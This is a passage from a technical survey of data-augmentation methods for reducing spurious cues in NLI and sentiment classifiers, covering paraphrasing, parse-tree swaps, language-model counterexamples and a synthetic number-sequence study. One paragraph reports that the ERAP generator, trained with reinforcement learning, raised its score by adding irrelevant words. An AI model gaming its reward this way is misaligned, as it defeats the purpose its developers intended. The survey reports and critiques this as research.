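Iyyer and colleagues used SCPN both to test classifiers and to augment their training data. They counted a held-out example as broken if the classifier got the original right but at least one of its paraphrases wrong. Adding paraphrases of the training sentences lowered the share of broken examples from 41.8% to 31.4% on SST, a collection of film-review sentences, and from 33.8% to 19.8% on SICK, a small NLI dataset. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets hardly changed. The training and test paraphrases used the same templates, and Iyyer and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to other templates.

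Crowdworkers agreed with the original label for only about 77% of the paraphrases that changed a classifier's prediction. In many of the other cases, the new prediction may have been correct.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with SynPG and AMRPG on three tasks. In MRPC, the classifier decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, in RTE whether one entails the other, and in SST-2 whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative. They added four paraphrases of each training example, each using a different common template, and gave each original four times the weight of a paraphrase in the loss. They then attacked the classifiers with SCPN paraphrases, using three templates for MRPC and five for the other two tasks. An example counted as broken if any of its paraphrases changed the prediction.

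| Measure (%) | No paraphrases | With SynPG | With AMRPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MRPC | 83.3 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Accuracy, RTE | 62.1 | 61.7 | 58.8 |
| Accuracy, SST-2 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Broken, MRPC | 52.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Broken, RTE | 58.1 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Broken, SST-2 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 36.7 |

Training on AMRPG paraphrases made predictions more stable on all three tasks, though only slightly on SST-2, and lowered accuracy on all three. The broken share, which counts examples where at least one paraphrase changes the prediction, rises with the number of paraphrases tried. If five paraphrases of an RTE example changed the prediction independently, a broken share of 58.1% would mean that each did so only 16% of the time, and 39.3% would mean 9.5%.

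A more stable classifier isn't necessarily a better one. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable, and with AMRPG paraphrases the RTE classifier was only about nine percentage points more accurate than random guessing between two labels.

Stability across paraphrases also doesn't show that a model relies less on a cue. A classifier that labels every review containing the word "zombie" negative will give the same answer for every paraphrase that keeps the word, even though it depends completely on that cue. SCPN mostly changes the structure and keeps the words, and label-preserving rewrites of this kind leave the link between a word and its label in place. Neither group tested examples in which a cue points to the wrong label, so their results don't show whether training on paraphrases weakens any particular cue.

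### Paraphrases with the wrong label

In NLI, a small change of meaning can change the correct label. *A man is walking through the woods* entails *A man is in the woods*, but a looser paraphrase of the premise, *A man is walking*, does not. In *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation*, Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger (2022) examined how often paraphrases change meaning and how this affects a classifier. They trained an NLI model, partly on HANS and Min and colleagues' examples, and ran it in both directions on pairs from ParaBank, a large collection of automatically generated paraphrases. By the model's predictions, 30% of the pairs differed too much in meaning to count as paraphrases.

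Sancheti and colleagues therefore built generators that take the desired relation as an extra input. The new sentence can be equivalent to the original, more general or more specific. One of these generators, ERAP, is trained with reinforcement learning. The training program scores each output and adjusts the generator to raise the score. Part of the score came from the NLI model, and the generator learned to raise that part by adding irrelevant words when it had to make a sentence more specific, as in *four girls do backbends and play outside with mexico*. To discourage this, Sancheti and colleagues added a second model that predicts the relation from the output alone, like a hypothesis-only baseline, and lowered the score when the prediction was correct.

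They then paraphrased the SICK test set and checked 1,253 of the resulting pairs by hand. The label carried over from the original was wrong for 218 of them, or 17%. They used these 218 pairs as an adversarial test of whether a classifier had learned the errors that paraphrasing introduces. The classifiers were based on RoBERTa and only had to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

| Paraphrases added to SICK | Ordinary test accuracy (%) | Adversarial test accuracy (%) |
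|---|---|---|
| None | 93.78 | 83.02 |
| Uncontrolled, all treated as equivalent | 93.68 | 69.72 |
| Equivalent, supervised generator | 94.62 | 77.98 |
| Equivalent, ERAP | 94.58 | 78.44 |
| Equivalent and more specific, supervised generator | 93.95 | 75.69 |
| Equivalent and more specific, ERAP | 93.86 | 69.72 |

Augmenting the training data with uncontrolled paraphrases raised errors on the 218 pairs from 37 to 66, while accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by only 0.1 points. Sancheti and colleagues call such learned errors augmentation artifacts. At best, controlling the relation prevented about two thirds of the extra errors, and every augmented classifier did worse on these pairs than the one trained on SICK alone.

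Adding more specific paraphrases made things worse, possibly because of a mistake in the rules for labeling the new pairs. If a premise entails a hypothesis, a more specific version of that premise does too. But the published rules also keep the label "does not entail" when the premise becomes more specific, which is safe only for contradictions. *A man is walking* doesn't entail *A man is in the woods*, but *A man is walking through the woods* does. The rule can fail for neutral pairs, which make up 57% of SICK's training set.

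### Exchanging parts of parse trees

Some methods make no attempt to preserve the meaning of a sentence and only try to keep its label correct. In substructure substitution (SUB2), which Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2021), in *Substructure Substitution*, tested on several tasks, a program does the following:

1. It picks a random part of a sentence in the training set, such as a noun phrase.
2. It picks another part with the same label from the original data.
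3. It replaces the first part with the second and adds the new sentence to the training set.
4. It repeats these steps until the training set has the desired size.

Swapping the subjects of *The cat is sleeping* and *I love books* produces *I is sleeping* and *The cat love books*. The subjects and verbs no longer agree, but the parse trees are still correct, which is enough for training a parser.

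Film reviews and news articles have no labelled parts, so for text classification Shi and colleagues tried several rules for which parts may replace each other: only constituents, only parts with the same number of words, or only parts of texts with the same class label. The next table compares the version they selected with two simpler methods, shuffling the words of a sentence and replacing a word with one that BERT predicts.

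| Task | Training data | No augmentation | Shuffled words | BERT's words | SUB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituency parsing, English forum posts (F1) | 50 sentences | 33.1 | 55.9 | 64.8 | 71.8 |
| News topics (accuracy, %) | About 600 texts | 44.8 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Film-review sentiment (accuracy, %) | About 800 sentences | 23.3 | 38.9 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

SUB2 did best each time, but on news topics shuffling the words gave almost as much improvement, so almost all of SUB2's gain there can't be due to syntax. Shi and colleagues also replaced the parse with an arbitrary tree that repeatedly splits the text in half. Accuracy was then 86.7% on news topics and 44.6% on sentiment, close to the results with real parses. They leave open whether explicit parse trees are useful here. With the full sentiment training set, SUB2 raised accuracy only from 55.7% to 56.6%.

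Shi and colleagues did not test for spurious cues, but their procedure should leave such cues about as strong as before if phrases can move only between texts with the same label. A phrase with "zombie" from a negative review would always end up in another negative review. Without that restriction, the phrase could also end up in a positive review, which would weaken the cue. But "amazing" could just as easily end up in a negative one, so useful words would lose their link to the label too. Shi and colleagues were surprised that dropping the restriction didn't necessarily hurt accuracy much.

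*TreeSwap* (Nagy, Lakatos and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to machine translation, swapping subjects and objects between two sentences and doing the same in their translations. This helped with small training sets in four language pairs, but made no significant difference on legal, medical or IT texts.

### Cropping and reordering sentences

Şahin and Steedman (2019), in *Data Augmentation via Dependency Tree Morphing for Low-Resource Languages*, borrowed two operations from image processing. Cropping keeps the main verb and one phrase that depends on it, so the Turkish sentence *Babası ona bir mektup yazdı* ("Her father wrote her a letter") becomes *Babası yazdı* ("Her father wrote"). Rotation moves the phrases around the verb, as in *Bir mektup yazdı babası ona*, which still means that the father wrote the letter, because Turkish marks grammatical roles with word endings. A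 verb with *n* movable phrases allows (*n* + 1)! orders, or 24 for this sentence, and the program picks *n* of them at random.

Training with the new sentences raised the accuracy of models that assign a word class to each word. For Irish, which had only 121 training sentences, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 76.4%, and for Lithuanian it rose from 61.5% to 68.3%. For Turkish, it rose only from 93.5% to 94.0%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since each is the best of six settings as measured on the test set.

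English relies on word order, so rotation can turn *The lawyer saw the actor* into *The actor saw the lawyer*. Şahin and Steedman expected rotation to add mostly noise in languages like English. But *Simple is Better!* (2020) applied it to English requests such as "show me the cheapest flight from atlanta to san francisco", and *Comparing Data Augmentation Methods for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2024) reports that it substantially improved results in English in both studies. People can probably still recognize a flight request when its words are out of order. In NLI, the same operation would be an inversion and usually change the label, so whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task as well as the sentence.

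### Adding a list of who does what to whom

Moosavi and colleagues left each training sentence intact and added the list of verbs and roles described earlier. An automatic role labeller produces the list, which covers at most three verbs. Special markers show where each part begins.

Besides HANS and the hard part of MNLI, they used three "stress tests" that add irrelevant words to MNLI pairs. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which a model might mistake for a sign of contradiction. The overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. The length test adds the same phrase five times to the premise. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the lists, averaged over five runs.

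| Test (%) | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 84.2 → 84.4 | 86.6 → 86.1 | 87.5 → 87.3 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 62.9 → 69.8 | 70.2 → 71.5 | 83.3 → 82.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 52.1 → 53.5 | 53.6 → 55.4 | 64.6 → 61.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 56.0 → 58.3 | 66.5 → 66.6 | 68.1 → 66.3 |
| MNLI, hard part | 75.3 → 75.9 | 79.4 → 79.0 | 80.6 → 80.3 |
| Stress test, negation | 55.5 → 56.3 | 57.6 → 60.6 | 57.3 → 57.2 |
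| Stress test, overlap | 59.5 → 60.2 | 62.7 → 67.5 | 65.5 → 63.7 |
| Stress test, length | 81.3 → 81.5 | 84.0 → 84.1 | 85.0 → 85.0 |

BERT improved on every test, but mostly by less than two points. Its largest gain, on lexical overlap, could be partly due to chance, because scores on that test varied widely between runs (by 7.8 points before and 5.6 after). RoBERTa didn't improve on any of them.

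The lists repeat words already in the sentence and leave the label unchanged, so they provide no counterexamples to any word cue. Moosavi and colleagues think the lists help the model focus on the important parts of a sentence.

The gains were larger on SWAG. Besides the subject-object swaps described earlier, Moosavi and colleagues made two other kinds of wrong continuation by copying the situation description and changing one element. One kind replaces the first verb with its opposite, such as "sitting" with "standing", and the other replaces a name with an unrelated one.

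| Test (%) | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite verb | 18.3 → 36.3 | 25.4 → 50.5 | 31.7 → 47.7 |
| Different name (190 examples) | 7.9 → 15.9 | 17.1 → 36.7 | 24.1 → 38.6 |

Knowing who does what to whom doesn't help much with these examples, because the description and the altered copy have the same roles. The lists may instead have weakened a general preference for repeated words. That preference remained strong in BERT, which still chose the right continuation for only 16% of the examples with a changed name, which is worse than chance.

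## Rewrites and counterexamples written by language models

Min et al. and Li et al. had to write a rule for each kind of counterexample. A language model can produce counterexamples for nearly any sentence from a short instruction. But the developer then has less control over what changes, and patterns in the model's writing can become new spurious cues.

### Generating new examples and filtering out cues

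Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, generated complete new examples instead of rewriting existing ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI or MNLI to write a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis. The label was often wrong, so they added a second loss. It pairs each real hypothesis *H* with its premise *P* and a wrong label *l*′, and penalizes the generator for making that combination probable:

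−Σ log(1 − p(*Hₜ* | *l*′, *P*, *H*₁, …, *Hₜ*₋₁))

An NLI model then discarded examples whose label it considered unlikely.

The generator had also learned the crowdworkers' habits. Wu and colleagues therefore applied Gardner and colleagues' *z*-test to single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. Their filter builds the new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features most strongly linked to each label in the data accepted so far, then rejects new examples that pair one of these features with its label. It rejected about 85% of the examples from the SNLI generator, so adding them unfiltered would have strengthened the cues. Wu and colleagues then trained the generator further to avoid such examples.

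The table shows results for BERT-base. The MNLI scores come from the matched development sets.

| Training data | Examples | MNLI (%) | MNLI, hard part (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 383,000 | 83.9 | 76.4 | 54.4 |
| Original MNLI and filtered new examples | 744,000 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 62.6 |
| Filtered MNLI and filtered new examples | 744,000 | 82.6 | 78.9 | 67.7 |

Filtering the original examples as well raised the HANS score by another five points. The amount of data can't explain this gain, because the two larger training sets are almost the same size, but chance might, since the standard deviation across five runs was 5.9 points for one set and 3.5 for the other. No part of the method is syntactic, as it measures word overlap directly but doesn't distinguish subjects from objects. Adding about 362,000 generated examples to MNLI raised the HANS score by eight points,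 compared with six for Min and colleagues' 405 inverted pairs.

### SALAD: masked words and reversed labels

In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on triplets, each containing an original text, a "positive" version with the same label and a "negative" version with a different label.

To make the positives, they first find out which word classes matter for the task. They fine-tune a classifier, delete all words of one class (all verbs, say) from the texts, and measure how far accuracy drops. If it hardly drops, they treat the class as irrelevant to the label. Verbs, nouns and adjectives mattered in all three tasks and adverbs in two, but words such as "for", "an" and "the" didn't matter. They then replace a few randomly chosen words from the irrelevant classes with a placeholder for an unknown word. They mask eight words in a film review but only one in an NLI example,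 and choose different words in each pass through the data.

Bae and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to write the negative examples. Their prompt lists the words from the relevant classes and instructs the model to change only a few of them so that the label reverses. In one review, the opening "Long, boring, blasphemous" became "Short, exciting, delightful", and most of the remaining words stayed the same. For natural language inference (NLI), the model turns entailments into contradictions and contradictions into entailments. Neutral pairs are left out.

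The classifier, RoBERTa-large, represents each text as a vector. If *d* is the distance between two vectors, *x* the original, *x*⁺ the positive and *x*⁻ the negative, the contrastive loss is

*L*₍CL₎ = max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*⁺) − *d*(*x*, *x*⁻) + α)

with the distances averaged over a group of examples. The margin α sets how much farther away the negative has to be. With a margin of 0.5, a positive at distance 0.4 and a negative at distance 0.6 give a loss of 0.3. The loss reaches zero when the negative is at least 0.5 farther from the original than the positive is. Training combines this with the usual classification loss, *L*₍CE₎:

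*L* = (1 − λ)*L*₍CE₎ + λ*L*₍CL₎

Bae and colleagues set λ to 0.3 for sexism detection and to 0.9 for film reviews and NLI, where the contrastive loss therefore has nine times the weight of the classification loss.

The training sets were small, with 1,707 film reviews, 2,072 sentences for sexism detection and 1,666 NLI pairs. The next table compares SALAD with ordinary training and with training that adds human edits, which change each text just enough to reverse its label. The "edited" test sets contain edits of the same kind.

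| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Human edits added | SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, original reviews | 94.1 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| Sentiment, edited reviews | 92.3 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Sentiment, tweets | 73.0 | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Sexism, original sentences | 92.7 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Sexism, edited sentences | 49.2 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| Sexism, another dataset | 81.0 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
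| NLI, original pairs | 87.5 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| NLI, edited pairs | 69.9 | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| NLI, hard part of MNLI (matched) | 73.3 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
| NLI, hard part of MNLI (mismatched) | 74.0 | 71.5 | 74.9 |

SALAD's largest gain was on edited sexism sentences, which resemble its negatives. It gained only about one point on the hard part of MNLI, which is a better test of hypothesis cues. Bae and colleagues did not measure the influence of any particular cue.

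The SALAD paper describes its method as teaching the model structural patterns, but the triplets don't require the model to learn any. Masking leaves the other words in their original order, and the negatives mostly keep that order too. Since the structure stays fixed while the label changes, SALAD can only target cues in the words. The model never has to tell *The lawyer saw the actor* from *The actor saw the lawyer*.

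The test for relevant word classes also can't distinguish spurious cues from meaningful words, because deleting either lowers accuracy. Bae and colleagues give the example of the name "Spielberg", which a model may link to positive reviews. It is a noun, so SALAD would never mask it. SALAD would also never mask "sleeping" or "nobody" in SNLI. Only the negatives can weaken such cues, and only if GPT-4o-mini keeps the word when it reverses the label.

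Bae and colleagues also tried replacing the masked positives with either random word edits (substituting a synonym, or inserting, deleting or swapping words) or paraphrases by a language model. The first row below is calculated from their main results.

| Added to the training data (accuracy in %) | Sentiment, other datasets | NLI, original and edited pairs | NLI, hard part of MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
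| Nothing | 85.6 | 78.7 | 73.6 |
| Negatives, without the contrastive loss | 89.6 | 71.4 | 68.8 |
| Negatives and random word edits | 91.5 | 79.1 | 73.8 |
| Negatives and paraphrases | 91.9 | 78.7 | 72.5 |
| Negatives and masked words (SALAD) | 92.2 | 84.7 | 74.5 |

The negatives alone made NLI accuracy worse, perhaps because none of them are neutral and because nobody checked their labels. The last three rows add both positives and the contrastive loss, so they don't show which of the two reversed the drop. The only grammar SALAD uses is word classes, which determine the words that the program masks and those that the prompt lists for GPT-4o-mini. The last three rows have the same negatives, so comparing them tests only the masking. Masking by word class beat random word edits by 0.7 points on other sentiment datasets and on the hard part of MNLI, and by 5.6 points on the original and edited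 NLI pairs. Masking the same number of words regardless of class would have been a cleaner comparison, since random edits also change the remaining words.

### CoBA: rebuilding a text from triples

SALAD asks the language model for small changes, whereas *CoBA* has it take the text apart and write a new one:

1. GPT-4o-mini breaks the text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh).
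2. Five classifiers, all fine-tuned on the original data, each list the five words that most affected their prediction for this text.
3. A word on a majority of the lists counts as "principal", which means that it presumably determines the label. A word on fewer lists counts as "spurious".
4. GPT-4o-mini changes triples that contain principal words so that the label changes. Triples with spurious words stay as they are.
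5. A program shuffles the remaining triples, deletes a few of them and swaps gendered words such as "he" and "she".
6. GPT-4o-mini turns the triples back into text.

One negative IMDb review complained about a confused timeline and called the film "not great". The rewritten review calls the film great but keeps the complaint. Because the complaint now occurs with a positive label, the rewritten review is a counterexample to any cue in it.

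CoBA uses a vote among classifiers because different classifiers rely on different words. In a positive review of a Nancy Drew film, BERT gave the most weight to "Nancy", while DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gave the most to "enjoyed". In a comparison of four classifiers using one measure of word importance, all four agreed in only 27% of cases on SST-2 and 9% on IMDb, but at least two agreed in over 80%.

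The vote works only if spurious cues differ between classifiers, but the strongest cues come from the dataset and probably affect all of them. Every SNLI hypothesis with "Nobody" that Poliak and colleagues counted was a contradiction, so most classifiers trained on SNLI would likely list the word. CoBA would then treat it as principal and might remove it while changing the label. Removing both the cue and its usual label strengthens the link between them, as the invented example with fragment *f* showed. CoBA also counts a triple with both principal and spurious words as spurious and leaves it alone, so evidence for the old label can survive in a text with the new label.

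The next table shows BERT-base's accuracy on the ordinary test sets.

| Training data (accuracy in %) | SST-2 | IMDb | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 91.5 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| With random word edits | 93.1 | 90.8 | 86.8 | 80.6 |
| With paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 88.7 |
| With CoBA, words chosen by a language model | 94.6 | 94.4 | 89.9 | 90.6 |
| With CoBA, words chosen by vote | 94.9 | 95.4 | 90.1 | 91.1 |

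BERT-base's 91.1% accuracy on MNLI is surprisingly high and needs independent confirmation, because RoBERTa-large, a much stronger model, scored 90.0% in Li and colleagues' experiments. Paraphrases alone also raised BERT's MNLI accuracy by 6.3 points, although they keep the label and provide no counterexamples.

CoBA raised BERT's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2% on IMDb reviews that people had edited to reverse the label, and from 70.2% to 75.8% on similar SNLI pairs. AutoCAD, an earlier method in which a language model fills in deleted parts of a sentence, reached 86.1% on the IMDb reviews and 75.6% on the SNLI pairs, so CoBA's vote and triples added little on these tests.

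CoBA's developers measured gender more directly than any other cue. They continued BERT's pretraining on IMDb reviews, with or without CoBA's rewrites, and tested whether the model preferred stereotyped sentences. The rewrites lowered the score from 58.6 to 51.4 on StereoSet and from 59.7 to 52.0 on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 means no preference.

An ablation on IMDb (a comparison with parts of the method switched off) shows how much the steps contribute:

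| Rewrites added to IMDb | BERT's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5 |
| Triples turned back into text without shuffling or gender swaps | 94.9 |
| With gender swaps only | 92.9 |
| With shuffling only | 95.7 |
| With both (the full method) | 95.4 |

The paper describes the second row of the ablation as rebuilding the triples "without any modifications". If the principal words were also left unchanged, taking the reviews apart and rewriting them accounts for 3.4 of the 3.9 points gained, and the improvement has little to do with weakening cues. If they were changed, the ablation still doesn't separate the effect of the label changes from that of the new wording.

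The results also depend on the number of classifiers and the number of words per classifier. Accuracy on SST-2 was 94.9% with five classifiers but 91.8% with one or three, which is lower than without any augmentation. It was 94.9% with five words per classifier and 91.8% with three.

CoBA's syntactic part is its triples, which record who does what to whom, much like Moosavi and colleagues' lists. But CoBA doesn't swap subjects and objects. Its shuffling reorders whole statements, which varies the form of the text without showing that a change of roles can change the label. The tests didn't include HANS, so they don't show whether CoBA affects the lexical overlap heuristic.

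### Counterexamples for chosen word pairs

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, begins with a list of cues and has a language model write counterexamples for each. The cues are bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, in SNLI hypotheses. For a bigram *w* and a label *l*, the score is

log(count(*w*, *l*)) × log(P(*l* | *w*) / P(*l*))

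The first factor gives some extra weight to common bigrams, and the second is pointwise mutual information for balanced data. Local mutual information, an older measure, uses the count itself instead of its logarithm. It ranks "in the" first for contradiction because this bigram occurs 33,127 times, although only 42% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions. With the logarithm, "in the" scores only about 2, and "nobody is", whose 1,784 occurrences are all in contradictions, comes first with 8.26.

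Román Jaimes considers "in the" uninformative, but Gardner and colleagues' test would give it a *z* of more than 30, far above their threshold of about 5. The new score favors strong cues and leaves out weak ones that occur often.

For each of the top bigrams, the program samples SNLI pairs and prompts GPT-5-mini to change the label by editing only the premise. For example, the hypothesis *A tall human standing* was neutral for a premise about a man in front of a class, and became an entailment when GPT-5-mini described him as "a tall man". Entailments become contradictions and vice versa, while half of the neutral pairs become entailments and the other half contradictions. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then check that each edit is small, the sentence natural and the label correct. The program discards any pair that either model rejects.

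In this paired design, every edit should change the label, so each hypothesis appears once with its old label and once with a new one. A bigram in the hypothesis therefore can't predict the label of both pairs. The share of contradictions among hypotheses with "nobody is" drops from 1.00 to 0.50.

Some of the cue remains, however, because no edit produces a neutral pair, so "nobody is" still rules out the neutral label. Any trace of GPT-5-mini's style in the premise also rules it out, since every premise the model wrote belongs to an entailment or a contradiction.

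Román Jaimes first trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact model similar to BERT, on SNLI, then trained it further on 14,631 original pairs and their 14,631 edited versions. This second stage used either those examples alone or "dynamic balanced sampling", which adds a new random sample of 29,262 SNLI pairs in each of the three passes through the data. The test set has 468 originals and their edited versions, made in the same way from held-out data. Consistency is the share of the 468 pairs of versions for which the model labels both correctly.

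| Training (%) | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on original and edited pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then original and edited pairs | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then original and edited pairs with random SNLI pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

A hypothesis-only model scores zero consistency on this test, because it must give both versions the same label. The rise from 63.5% to 81.0% therefore shows that the model uses the premise better on these examples. The test doesn't measure how well this improvement extends to other cues or writers, because it reuses the top bigrams and GPT-5-mini wrote the edited premises in both sets.

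Román Jaimes attributes the drop in SNLI accuracy to catastrophic forgetting, in which further training on new data destroys what a model learned earlier. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to predict "neutral" too rarely, because only about one sixth of the original and edited pairs have that label, compared with one third of SNLI. Adding the random pairs raises the share to about one quarter.

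Comparing the two kinds of further training isolates the effect of the random SNLI pairs, which protected ordinary accuracy without changing consistency. It doesn't isolate the effect of targeting the bigrams. Isolating that effect would require a control with the same number of edited premises for randomly chosen hypotheses. The only syntactic information the method uses is which two words are adjacent in each bigram.

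### Newer work on quality and testing

Language models often fail to change the label when asked to. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) lets the model try again after each failure, using feedback such as which words most affected the classifier's prediction, and stopping as soon as the prediction changes. When Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the examples with its own written criticism as feedback, BERT's prediction changed for 99.6% of IMDb reviews. On SNLI, it changed for 68.0% of examples when Llama edited the hypothesis and 56.6% when it edited the premise, compared with 53.4% and 40.2% for a single request.

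Wang and colleagues report that training on these rewrites improves accuracy on both original and human-edited test sets. But a rewrite can change the classifier's prediction without changing the correct label. If the classifier relies on negation words to detect contradictions, the language model could change the prediction by adding one that doesn't affect the correct label. The example would then be mislabeled as a contradiction, and training on it would strengthen the classifier's reliance on negation words.

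Poor rewrites can also lower overall accuracy. *Macro* (2026) compares several ways of generating label-changing rewrites in multiple languages. Only its own method improved accuracy on both classification datasets it used for augmentation. Rewrites from another method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use rewrites to test whether a classifier depends on a cue, which can't be determined from the accuracy figures for SALAD and CoBA. A language model reads MNLI examples without their labels and proposes cues, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the cue. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data then select the cues linked to a label. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.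 If the classifier's probability for the cue's usual label falls, the classifier was probably relying on the cue.

Ten cues passed the statistical tests, including three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and hypothesis length. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this combination is strongly linked to contradiction.

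In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. The cause of a change is harder to identify, since GPT-4o can alter other properties of the sentence along with the cue. When several cues occur together, GPT-4o removes them all at once, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of each.

Ravuru and Srivastava used the cues they had confirmed to reweight the original examples in a product of experts, instead of adding these edits to the training data. The reweighting raised BERT's HANS accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%, close to the 67.7% that Wu and colleagues achieved with generated examples. RoBERTa gained only 4.1 points, but it had started at 74.5%.

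## Whether models learn syntax or move to another cue

A model that gets better at counterexamples to a cue probably relies less on that cue, but the improvement doesn't show what it uses instead. After training on inverted sentences, BERT may have begun to compare subjects and objects, or it may have learned that two nouns in reversed order mean "not entailed". In both cases, it would do well on sentences that resemble the new examples.

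### An artificial task with two features

English sentences have too many features to separate these possibilities cleanly. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, therefore trained small neural networks, without any pretraining, to classify sequences of ten numbers. The correct label is 1 if the sequence has a certain "strong" feature and 0 if it doesn't. The "weak" feature, which plays the part of the spurious cue, is the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. They tried four strong features:

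| Strong feature | Example | Difficulty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 280 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 2 2 11 12 4 | 80,000 |
| Its first and last numbers are the same | 2 4 11 12 2 | 120,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 11 12 2 2 4 | 250,000 |

The last column is the minimum description length (MDL), which measures how hard it is for a network to learn to detect the feature. To calculate it, researchers divide the data into blocks and train a classifier on more and more of them. Before each new block, the classifier predicts whether each sequence in that block has the feature, and the total is

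MDL = Σ −log₂ p(correct answer | training on the earlier blocks)

The total is low if the classifier soon gives the correct answers a high probability.

The original training set had 200,000 sequences. Half contained both the strong feature and the number 2 and had the label 1. The other half contained neither and had the label 0, so the presence of a 2 predicted the label perfectly. Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of sequence. "Weak-only" sequences contain a 2 but not the strong feature, and have the label 0. They are counterexamples to the cue, like non-entailed pairs with full word overlap. "Strong-only" sequences have the strong feature but no 2, and have the label 1, like entailed pairs with little overlap. The number of each kind ranged from 0 to 100,000. They trained 1,191 networks to cover all combinations of these amounts for four strong features, with about three runs each.

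A regression estimated how accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of added sequences:

| Sequences added | Effect on weak-only accuracy | Effect on strong-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-only | 0.37 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Strong-only | −0.14 | 0.46 |

Averaged over the four strong features, counterexamples taught the networks that a 2 isn't enough for the label 1, but not that the strong feature is enough without a 2. For the hardest feature, training on sequences with a 2 but no strong feature did not improve accuracy on sequences with the strong feature but no 2. For the other three, it improved that accuracy a little, but it improved accuracy on sequences with only a 2 three to five times as much.

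Part of this result follows from the design. If the training set has no strong-only sequences, the rule "answer 1 if both features are present" fits every example as well as the intended rule. Networks trained with many counterexamples often behaved as if they had learned this alternative rule. On the two hardest features, they made no errors on the other three kinds of sequence but still tended to answer 0 on strong-only sequences, which contain no 2.

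### From one weak rule to another

Small additions to the training data often changed the networks' rule without making them use the strong feature. At first, the networks answered 1 if a sequence contained a 2 and 0 otherwise. With up to about 2,000 strong-only sequences, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on sequences that had the strong feature and stagnated or fell on those that didn't. This is what happens when a network simply answers 1 more often for sequences without a 2. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of sequence together only with larger additions. The pattern for weak-only additions was similar but noisier.

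Jha and colleagues checked this interpretation by comparing how often the networks output 1 for strong-only sequences and for sequences with neither feature. These sequences differ only in the strong feature, so a network that does not use it must output 1 equally often for both. The difference between the two rates stayed flat up to about 1% and then grew.

A network can also stop using the cue without learning the intended feature. When the strong feature was the hardest one and the training set had as many weak-only sequences as sequences with both features, the presence of a 2 barely affected the answers. But the strong feature didn't determine them either, unless the training set had many strong-only sequences. In some settings, extra counterexamples lowered accuracy. Jha and colleagues suspect that the networks had then learned particular pairs of neighbouring numbers, which didn't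 help in testing because the test sequences used different numbers.

### Why BERT might need fewer examples

These results seem to conflict with those for BERT. Min and colleagues added only 405 inverted pairs, about 0.1% of the MNLI training data, yet BERT's gains extended to relative clauses and prepositional phrases. BERT also got better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed overlap pairs, rather than just answering "not entailed" more often, although it may have relied partly on a new cue such as noun order.

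One reason for the contrast may be that MNLI is less extreme than the number task. Only about 2,200 of its roughly 130,000 entailments have full word overlap, so BERT trains on many entailments without the cue. Jha and colleagues found that counterexamples work only if the training data already has enough examples without the cue. However, many low-overlap entailments depend on world knowledge, so they may teach the model little about subjects and objects.

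Pretraining offers another explanation. Earlier researchers had trained simple classifiers on BERT's internal representations and could recover who does what to whom with over 90% accuracy, even though BERT fails on HANS. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a model's use of a feature depends on two things: how easily the model can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides against the competing cue. They measured the first with the ratio

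MDL(weak feature) / MDL(strong feature)

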